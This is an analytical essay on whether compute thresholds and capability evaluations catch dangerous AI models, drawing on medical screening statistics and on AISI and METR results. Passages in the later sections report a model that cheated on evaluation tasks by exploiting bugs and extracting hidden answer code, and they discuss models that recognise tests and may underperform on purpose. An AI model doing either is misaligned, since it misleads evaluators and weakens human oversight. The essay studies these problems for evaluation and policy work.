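The first-appearance argument had an early test in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if it had continued the trend of earlier versions. Epoch AI concludes that it very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on refining a smaller model, because new reasoning techniques gave better returns than further pre-training and competitors left little time for a larger one.

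A legislator who followed Transformer's earlier advice to put the cutoff between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5 might have chosen 10^26 FLOP, which is the American states' cutoff. It is unknown whether GPT-5 exceeded that amount, and Epoch gives no FLOP figure for it. It is uncertain whether even GPT-4.5 did. Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. But Epoch's article on GPT-5 uses an illustrative pre-training cost of $200 million for GPT-4.5, which would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices.

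GPT-5 therefore can't be called a miss without a compute figure below the cutoff and evidence that it had the specified dangerous capability. It is a counterexample to the strict claim that the most capable model is always the one trained with the most compute. Regulation needs only the weaker claim that the first dangerous model will be above the cutoff, whether or not it is the largest.

How well this weaker version holds depends on where the cutoff is set. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of them were below about 6 × 10^25. A cutoff of 10^26 would have missed these models and any new abilities they had, while a cutoff of 10^25 would have caught those that used at least half of GPT-4's compute. Epoch expected the slowdown to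 be temporary, and its article with the Google DeepMind writers predicts that new capabilities will probably keep arising where developers use the most compute.

### Are open-weight models slipping under the line?

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bears on what happens after a capability first appears. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, with *closed* models, which users can reach only through the developer. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking problems. It also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

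GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, was the strongest open-weight model. On the short problems, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short problems but did considerably worse on the networks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models.

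AISI gives no compute figures, but the developers have published enough for a rough calculation. *GLM-5* (2026), the GLM-5 Team's report on the earlier GLM-5 model, gives that model's size and training data. DeepSeek gives V4-Pro's size and says it was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, while a page of technical notes, *deepseek v4 pro*, gives 33 trillion. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those active parameters.

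| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 to 33 trillion | 9.4 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Pro's pre-training compute is just below the European cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. The EU also counts later training stages, which would need to add only 3% to 6% to put the model over. For R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A similar share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.1 × 10^25. GLM-5 would need about 46% more compute to reach the cutoff. GLM-5.2, the version that AISI tested, may have had further training, and its total compute is unknown.

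It would therefore be wrong to call either model a miss at 10^25. V4-Pro is more clearly below the American states' cutoff of 10^26, since reaching it would have taken about ten times the model's pre-training compute. If a law defined "dangerous" as the ability to solve hacking problems as well as Opus 4.5 does, V4-Pro would very probably be a dangerous model that the states' cutoff misses, but if the definition required the ability to sustain an attack on a network, it might not be dangerous at all. AISI ranked the models without setting a level at which hacking ability counts as dangerous. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Its simulated networks had no active defenders.

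V4-Pro may have caught up faster than better algorithms alone would allow. Epoch speculatively estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a predecessor of Opus 4.5, used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Opus 4.5 used a similar amount, V4-Pro matched it on the short problems five months later with about a fifteenth of the compute. At 3-fold to 6-fold a year, five months of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1. Epoch's estimate may be a poor guide to Opus 4.5, or Anthropic may have used more compute than these problems require. Developers can also train on text written by stronger models, and so benefit from compute that doesn't appear in their own totals. Whichever explanation is right, a regulator who relied on the table of yearly reductions could greatly overestimate how long competitors will take to catch up.

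The same tests give the cutoff's defenders some support. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AISI had seen, though the institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI was about to release for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the most recent leading models. So the newest abilities appeared first in closed models from two of the richest developers, whose training runs are likely to be among the largest.

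If the gap of 4 to 7 months persists, catching those models first would give defenders roughly that long to act before anyone could download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly predicts that any frontier capability will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

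## Can the screen's misses be counted if models below the cutoff are not evaluated?

If evaluators test only flagged models, they cannot count the dangerous ones below the FLOP cutoff, so they cannot calculate the screen's sensitivity from their own records. Statisticians call this *partial verification*, which means that true status is checked only for the cases that a first test flagged.

Suppose that, in the invented example, investigators identify all 15 dangerous models among the 50 flagged. If 5 of the 950 models below the cutoff are also dangerous, the screen's sensitivity is 15/20, or 75%. If 45 of them are, it is 15/60, or 25%. The regulator's records are identical in both cases. The screen's PPV is also 30% in both, and its specificity falls only from 96.4% to 96.3%.

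A regulator can still use the records to compare two cutoffs. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that a trial that verifies only positives can measure the ratio of two tests' sensitivities, but not either sensitivity itself. Suppose that a cutoff ten times higher would flag 20 of the 50 models, including 9 of the 15 dangerous ones. Its sensitivity is then 60% of the lower cutoff's, which means 45% if the lower cutoff catches 75% of dangerous models and 15% if it catches 25%. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* describes another ratio, the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. The lower cutoff flags 24 more harmless models and 6 more dangerous ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. A regulator could reject the higher cutoff on these figures without knowing how many dangerous models both cutoffs miss.

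### What medical statisticians can correct

The simplest way to handle unverified cases is to leave them out. In the invented example, that leaves 15 dangerous models, all flagged, so the screen's sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its specificity appears to be zero, because all 35 remaining harmless models were flagged too.

The error persists when doctors verify only a few negatives. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, imagines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors verify all 170 positives and find that 80 have the disease. They verify only 83 of the 830 negatives and find that 2 of those 83 have it. Among verified patients, sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and specificity appears to be 47%.

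Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the unverified negatives have the disease as often as the verified ones. Since doctors checked a tenth of the negatives and found 2 cases, there should be about 20 cases among all the negatives. Sensitivity is then 80/(80 + 20), or 80%, which is the true value.

Alonzo applies the correction to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, who had an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. Doctors verified 50 of the 80 positives and only 28 of the 407 negatives. The correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. But doctors may have chosen those 28 because something else about them suggested disease, in which case the other 379 were less likely to have it and 24% is too low. If we assume nothing about the unverified patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%. De Groot,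 Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers cannot test the correction's assumption, because it concerns information that nobody recorded.

A regime that evaluates no models below the cutoff has no results from that group to scale up. In *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) analysed a bowel-cancer screening study with the same gap. Of 5,727 people, 367 were positive on at least one of two stool tests, and doctors found cancers or large growths in 29 of them. Nobody verified the other 5,360. Liu and colleagues therefore used *priors*, which are assumptions about the tests' sensitivities that the data then update. With the range they considered reasonable, they estimated that the two tests together caught 81% of cases. A pessimistic prior gave 40%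 and an optimistic one 95%. When they allowed each test any sensitivity from 0 to 100%, the 95% interval for the pair ran from 3% to 99%. All of these results used the same 29 cases, so they depended mostly on the assumptions.

Researchers sometimes fill the gap by counting as healthy everyone who tested negative and stayed well. In *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) calculate that a breast-cancer scan that detects 86% of cancers will appear to detect about 98% if only a tenth of the cancers it misses are ever discovered. They also cite a mammography trial in which both screening tests and a year of ordinary follow-up missed 81 of 335 cancers. The investigators learned of those 81 only because they had planned a longer follow-up.

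A regulator would make the same mistake by treating a small model as harmless because no one had reported an incident. The model may have a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet, or a user may have caused harm that nobody traced to the model.

### A random audit of 100 models

The direct remedy is to evaluate a random sample of models below the cutoff. Suppose auditors in the invented example evaluate 100 of the 950 unflagged models, make no errors, and find none dangerous. The standard correction would then give the screen a sensitivity of 100%, although its true sensitivity is 75%.

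This result is quite likely. Each of the 5 dangerous models has to fall among the 850 that the auditors did not choose. The chance is 850/950 for the first, 849/949 for the second if the first was left out, and so on:

850/950 × 849/949 × 848/948 × 847/947 × 846/946 ≈ 0.57

The audit therefore finds nothing 57% of the time. To see how many dangerous models it could have overlooked, we can keep adding factors to the product until it drops below 5%. With 26 dangerous models, the chance of finding none is 5.3%, and with 27 it is 4.7%. The 95% upper limit is 26 missed models, so the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 15/(15 + 26), or 37%. An audit of this size cannot confidently exclude 26 missed models, but this doesn't mean that number is likely.

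If a random sample of n models contains no cases, the upper limit on the share of cases in the population is about 3/n. For a sample of 100, this is 3%, which is 28 or 29 of the 950 models. The exact limit is a little lower because the auditors examined more than a tenth of the population.

Larger audits narrow the range, but slowly:

| Invented example: models audited, of 950 | Chance of finding none if 5 are dangerous | Upper limit on missed models if none is found | Lowest plausible screen sensitivity |
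|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 26 | 37% |
| 200 | 31% | 12 | 56% |
| 300 | 15% | 7 | 68% |
| 475 | 3% | 4 | 79% |

Even the smallest of these audits requires twice as many evaluations as the regime itself, which tests only 50 models.

Finding one dangerous model would also leave the screen's sensitivity uncertain. An audit of 100 models finds exactly one of the 5 dangerous ones about 34% of the time. Scaling up from that one gives an estimate of 9.5 missed models and a sensitivity of 61%, compared with 100% if the audit had found none. The upper limit is 42 missed models, which would mean a sensitivity of 26%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows the same instability in medicine. In its hypothetical cancer study, doctors biopsy 40 of 400 patients with normal scans. The scan's corrected sensitivity is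 57% if 5 of the 40 have cancer, 77% if 2 do, and 100% if none does. The paper also examines a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% and no confidence interval. One missed case among the women whose disease status doctors had verified would have reduced that sensitivity to 70%.

Auditors also need a list of models to sample from. They can download open-weight models, but they may not know about a model that a company uses only internally. Padding the list with trivial models weakens the audit. If the list included the 9,000 tiny harmless models considered earlier, a random sample of 100 would miss all 5 dangerous models 95% of the time. The upper limit on the number of missed models would then be about 290, and the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 5%.

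### Sampling near the cutoff

Auditors could improve their chance of finding a dangerous model by sampling more heavily where such models are most likely to be. Suppose, in the invented example, that 150 of the 950 models are within a factor of ten of the cutoff and 800 are further below it, and that 4 of the 5 dangerous models are in the nearer group. If auditors choose 80 models from the nearer group and 20 from the rest, the chance of finding no dangerous models falls from 57% to about 4%.

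The auditors then have to weight each model they evaluate by the inverse of its chance of selection, a general method that Alonzo describes. A dangerous model found in the nearer group counts as 150/80, or about 1.9, models, and one found in the other group counts as 800/20, or 40. Without the weights, the auditors would overstate the share of all unflagged models that are dangerous, because they sampled more heavily from the group where dangerous models were more common.

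Sampling this way relies on the link between compute and danger that the audit is supposed to check. Narrow biological tools need so little compute that the dangerous ones could be far below the cutoff. If all 5 were in the larger group, the audit would find none 88% of the time. That result would still be compatible with as many as 109 dangerous models among the group's 800, because only 20 of them were evaluated. Without an assumption that danger is rare there, the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 12%, compared with 37% after a simple random sample. A regulator that mainly wants to find dangerous models should concentrate on those near the cutoff, but one that wants to measure the screen's sensitivity has to evaluate more of the models that seem unlikely to be dangerous.

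### When the audit test makes mistakes

These calculations assume that auditors detect every dangerous model they evaluate. In the invented example, the regime's own evaluation would detect only 2 of the 5 dangerous models below the cutoff. If auditors used it on a random sample of 100 models below the cutoff, they would detect none of the 5 about 81% of the time. If they detected none and knew that the evaluation catches only 40% of dangerous models below the cutoff, their upper limit on missed models would rise from 26 to 68, and the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 18%. If they wrongly assumed that the evaluation was perfect, they would still report a limit of 26.

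False alarms distort the audit in the opposite direction. The same evaluation would wrongly flag 42 of the 945 harmless models below the cutoff, so a sample of 100 would produce between 4 and 5 false alarms on average and only 0.2 true detections. Auditors who counted every positive as a dangerous model would estimate on average that the screen misses about 44 dangerous models, and put its sensitivity at 25%. When dangerous models are this rare, a false-positive rate of 4% is enough to make a fairly good screen look very poor. Auditors would have to confirm each positive with a more thorough test, which is practical for 4 or 5 models but would not find the dangerous models that tested negative.

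Using a weaker test below the cutoff than above it adds another problem. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who can straighten their elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Doctors X-rayed those who could not straighten it, but mostly telephoned the others after 7 to 10 days to ask about symptoms. The study combined the two kinds of check as if they were equivalent. However, 181 of the patients who could straighten their elbow had been X-rayed, contrary to the plan. After a correction based on those patients, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. Similarly, testing large AI models thoroughly but only sending a short questionnaire to the developers of small ones would mean using two definitions of "dangerous".

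### Does anyone sample below the cutoff?

It is unclear whether any regulator or institute systematically samples models below a cutoff. CAISI and the UK's AISI have both tested DeepSeek models that appear to be below California's cutoff. But AISI chose the strongest open-weight models to compare with closed ones, rather than a random sample. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but nobody can extrapolate the results to all models below a cutoff.

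Selective testing can still set an upper limit on the screen's sensitivity. In the invented example, if testers confirm that 2 models below the cutoff are dangerous, sensitivity is at most 15/17, or 88%. Finding more such models can only lower that limit. A regulator needs a second source to estimate how many dangerous models remain undiscovered.

### Estimating misses from two overlapping sources

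Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to count animals. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark them and release them, then count the marked fish in a later catch. If that catch includes a quarter of the marked fish, it probably includes about a quarter of all the fish.

For AI, the two catches could be incident reports and tests by outside researchers. Take the version of the invented example in which 45 dangerous models are below the cutoff. Suppose that incident reports identify 15 of them and outside testers identify 12, with 4 on both lists. The testers found 4 of the 15 reported models, so if they found the same share of all dangerous models, the total is

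15 × 12 / 4 = 45

The two lists contain 23 different models, which leaves 22 that neither source found. Combined with the 15 dangerous models above the cutoff, the estimate gives the correct sensitivity of 25%.

The method works only if appearing on one list makes a model neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Popular models probably attract both misuse and testers, which would increase the overlap. If the overlap were 9 models instead of 4, the estimated total would be 15 × 12 / 9 = 20, and the screen's sensitivity would appear to be 43%. Testers might instead avoid models with known incidents to find something new, which would reduce the overlap. With an overlap of 2, the estimated total would be 90 and the sensitivity would appear to be 14%. If the lists didn't overlap at all, the formula would give no finite answer.

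Fanshawe and colleagues' data on repeated faecal tests show the first problem in real patients. The first test detected 9 cancers, and the second detected 8 of those 9 and no others. Capture-recapture therefore gives 9 × 8 / 8 = 9 cancers in total, but hospital records showed a tenth.

Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, adapted the method to screening in which doctors verify only the positives. One version, as Fanshawe and colleagues explain, allows the two tests to be linked but assumes that the link, measured by an odds ratio, is equally strong among people with and without the disease. With two lists of dangerous models, the number that neither source found would be

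odds ratio × (models only in reports × models only found by testers) / models on both lists

In the case with an overlap of 9, incident reports alone identify 6 models and testers alone identify 3. An odds ratio of 1 means no link between the two sources and gives 1 × 6 × 3 / 9 = 2 undiscovered models, for the total of 20. An odds ratio of 13.5 gives 27, for the true total of 45. A regulator could try to measure the ratio among harmless models by checking how often incident reports and testers both flag the same one. But the link may be stronger among dangerous models, because the most capable of them could attract both criminals and researchers.

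Both sources must also use the same definition of "dangerous" and count versions of a model in the same way. An incident shows that someone caused harm with a model, which doesn't prove that the model has the specified capability. If the two sources report copies of one model under different names, the overlap could be missed and the estimate inflated. The method does worst with models that neither source could ever find, such as one that a company keeps for internal use, because even an almost perfect overlap between incident reports and outside tests on public models would provide no information about them.

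## How often does a capability evaluation get the answer wrong?

Neither the regime nor an audit of models below the cutoff can be more accurate than the evaluation it uses. In the invented example, the evaluation has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity among flagged models. Almost no comparable figures exist for real evaluations of dangerous capabilities, though evaluators have documented several ways these tests go wrong.

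### From a score to a verdict

An evaluation produces a score, such as the share of hacking problems that a model solves. A model tests positive if its score reaches the *capability threshold*, the score at which evaluators start to treat a model as having the dangerous capability. Otherwise it tests negative. Lowering the threshold flags more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, so an evaluation's sensitivity depends on the threshold.

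The score is also only an indirect measure of danger. Evaluators can't let someone build a weapon to find out whether a model would help, so they use exam questions, simulated networks or safe laboratory tasks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that a model with middling scores on general benchmarks may still be able to assist a cyberattack, because general scores often don't measure specific harms.

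Calculating an evaluation's sensitivity requires knowing independently which models are dangerous. Doctors can often check a quick test against a biopsy, but the only check available for an AI model is usually another evaluation, which may have the same weaknesses. Evaluators can confirm that a model is capable of an attack by watching it complete one, but they can't rule out the capability if it fails. The models known to be dangerous are therefore mostly ones that some test has already caught, which inflates the evaluation's apparent sensitivity just as partial verification inflates the screen's.

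Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends using a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. Evaluators run their test on it and record how often the test detects the capability. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the detection rate. Even a published rate would be only a guide, because a model chosen or trained as a clear case may be easier to detect than a borderline one.

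### Too few attempts

Suppose that a dangerous model has a probability p of succeeding at a task on any one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is

P(no success in n attempts) = (1 − p)^n

If evaluators treat a single success as a positive result, this is the chance that they wrongly clear the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model finished a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. A model with a 30% success rate would fail three attempts in a row 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and ten in a row about 3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models in the same comparison had only five attempts with the full computing budget. With that many attempts, a model with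 a 30% success rate would have had a 17% chance of failing every time and looking unable to finish the attack.

The 30% estimate is uncertain because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). Three attempts would all fail about 80% of the time if the true rate were 7%, and 4% of the time if it were 65%.

Partial scores use more of the evidence. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Even with three unlucky attempts, Mythos Preview would probably still have completed more steps, although an average cannot show whether a model can complete the last few.

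By May, AISI had tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could explain the improvement, because two equally good models that succeeded 9 times in 20 between them would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site and which the April version never completed. Chance is a less likely explanation for that result. AISI had cautioned in April that the failure on Cooling Tower didn't prove the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. A regulator who recorded the April result as a negative for Mythos Preview would have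 had to reverse it within weeks, when a newer version with the same name succeeded.

A definition of "dangerous" should also specify the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, evaluators who make 10 attempts have an 82% chance of seeing no success, but a user who makes 100 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated failures on a real network might alert its defenders, but someone who has downloaded a model and wants help with a weapon can ask it the same question repeatedly without alerting anyone.

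### How many clean results are enough?

Kaur applies this formula to tests that consist of many separate prompts. The *harm rate* is the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. The table shows how many prompts a test needs if every answer is harmless.

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
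| The odds of this harm rate, against half of it, fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The same odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 5% for n. In the other rows, each harmless answer multiplies the odds by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is barely below 1 when p is small. Kaur examined eight public test sets of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to meet the first standard at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and none is large enough at 1 in 1,000.

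Kaur assumes the harm rates, a fixed rule for scoring answers, and roughly independent prompts. The last assumption is optimistic, because test sets often contain many variants of one prompt. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts is equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

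These sample sizes concern how often a model gives harmful answers, which depends on its willingness as well as its ability. A model that refuses 999 requests out of 1,000 may be able to answer all of them. Kaur's analysis of skilled testers is more useful for a capability evaluation. Suppose that an expert's campaign of prompting would draw out the capability from 90% of models that have it, and would wrongly seem to do so in 10% of models that don't. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth. Achieving the same reduction by counting harmful answers would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the false-positive rate were 85% instead of 10%, a failed campaign would cut the odds only to two-thirds. These percentages are illustrative and don't describe any real method. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one attempt, even if it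 contains a hundred prompts, because the expert bases each prompt on the answers to earlier ones.

### Weak tools and small budgets

Extra attempts don't help if every attempt has the same handicap. If a task takes 20 million tokens and evaluators stop the model at 2.5 million, its chance of success on each attempt, p, is zero, and it will fail however often they repeat the test.

AISI limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. It does this to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. With the limit in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time. AISI found that performance on the simulated networks was still improving when the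 100-million-token budget ran out.

The choice of scaffold, the software used to run the model, can matter as much as the budget. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report from November 2026, describes ShellBench, a benchmark of office and household tasks. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with one scaffold and 38.1% with another, so the scaffold would have determined whether the model reached a 50% threshold. Evaluators couldn't correct for this by adding a standard margin to every score, because the effect differs between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the first scaffold and lost to it with the second. ShellBench doesn't test dangerous abilities, but evaluations of those abilities use scaffolds too.

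### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This makes it harder to assume that a test score matches what the model would do elsewhere, though it doesn't establish that the model performed below its ability.

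The formula for repeated attempts would not hold if a model underperformed deliberately, because its attempts would all fail for the same reason rather than independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model recognises the test and fails every attempt on purpose, and that otherwise it succeeds on 30% of attempts. The chance of no success in ten attempts is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7^10, or about 22%, compared with 3% if the model never fails on purpose. More attempts cannot bring it below 20%. A positive control would not reveal the problem if the reference model never underperforms deliberately.

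METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks checking for this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't traditionally get before a release.

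### How harmless models test positive

False alarms are likely when a test is easier than the real task it represents. On AISI's undefended networks, for example, a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. Mythos Preview's success there is a true positive if "dangerous" means able to attack a small, poorly defended network. But AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one, so a regulator who defines "dangerous" that way might raise a false alarm by counting the result as positive.

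Faulty scoring can also make a harmless model appear dangerous, and repeated attempts make this more likely. If a harmless model has a 1% chance of being wrongly scored as successful on each attempt, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. Evaluators who make many attempts to avoid missing a capability should therefore check how the model succeeded and whether it can do so again.

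Tests with clear right answers may also overstate a model's usefulness in messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure and inferred the benchmark estimates from a general index of ability. The low figures could also partly reflect weak prompting by busy staff, in which case they understate what a determined user could achieve.

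METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A model could pass a coding-based threshold for automating AI research and still lack the judgement the research requires.

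### One model, three scores

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change this estimate.

The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

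| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given here |

If a law had set its threshold at 50 hours, the model would have tested negative under the standard rule and positive under the other two. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success could produce a false positive. But counting it as a failure could produce a false negative, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids classifying them either way, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The missing cases aren't a random sample, just as patients whose test results doctors never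 verify aren't.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to improve AI systems falls short of "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

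Besides cheating, the choice of tasks can also make estimates unstable. When METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. A test also becomes less precise once a model can solve its hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes a METR researcher who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". The longer tasks in the November update should help. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

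### Classifying a model as a precaution

When evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer can apply the safeguards for a dangerous model as a precaution. OpenAI has done this by treating models as "High" risk, the level below Critical. A developer that does this accepts some false alarms in order to avoid misses.

How bad each error is matters for a model that passes as well as for one that tests positive. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one, Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 to L. In the invented example, a flagged model that passes the evaluation still has odds of 3 to 28 of being dangerous, so releasing it makes sense only if L is below about 9. If L is 100, a pass would justify release only if the evaluation's sensitivity were raised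 to just over 98%, with its specificity still at 80%.

Suppose the evaluators in the invented example also apply safeguards to 12 of the 31 flagged models that tested negative, because their results were close. If 2 of the 12 are dangerous, the evaluators catch 14 of the 15 flagged dangerous models instead of 12, but false alarms rise from 7 to 17. The PPV drops from 63% to 45%. Overall sensitivity rises from 60% to 70%, still below the 75% ceiling.

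Because some "High" labels are precautionary, a researcher who counted every "High" model as dangerous would overestimate how common dangerous models are. Developers should therefore record whether they found a dangerous capability or only failed to rule it out.

The same problem arises in evaluating a whole company. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Naam says Anthropic expects to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so the verdict depends on whether Anthropic has to prove that it has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence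 that METR considered most useful.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Critics of precaution could point to a trial that tested people instead of models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one group of 77 could also use leading language models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

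The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. AI access made no detectable difference, even though the same kinds of model score very well on written biology tests. Participants often failed to get accurate answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

If a company had classified one of these models as "High" for biology, the trial would not by itself prove the classification wrong, because so few people finished that it was a weak test. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance (its sensitivity) of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

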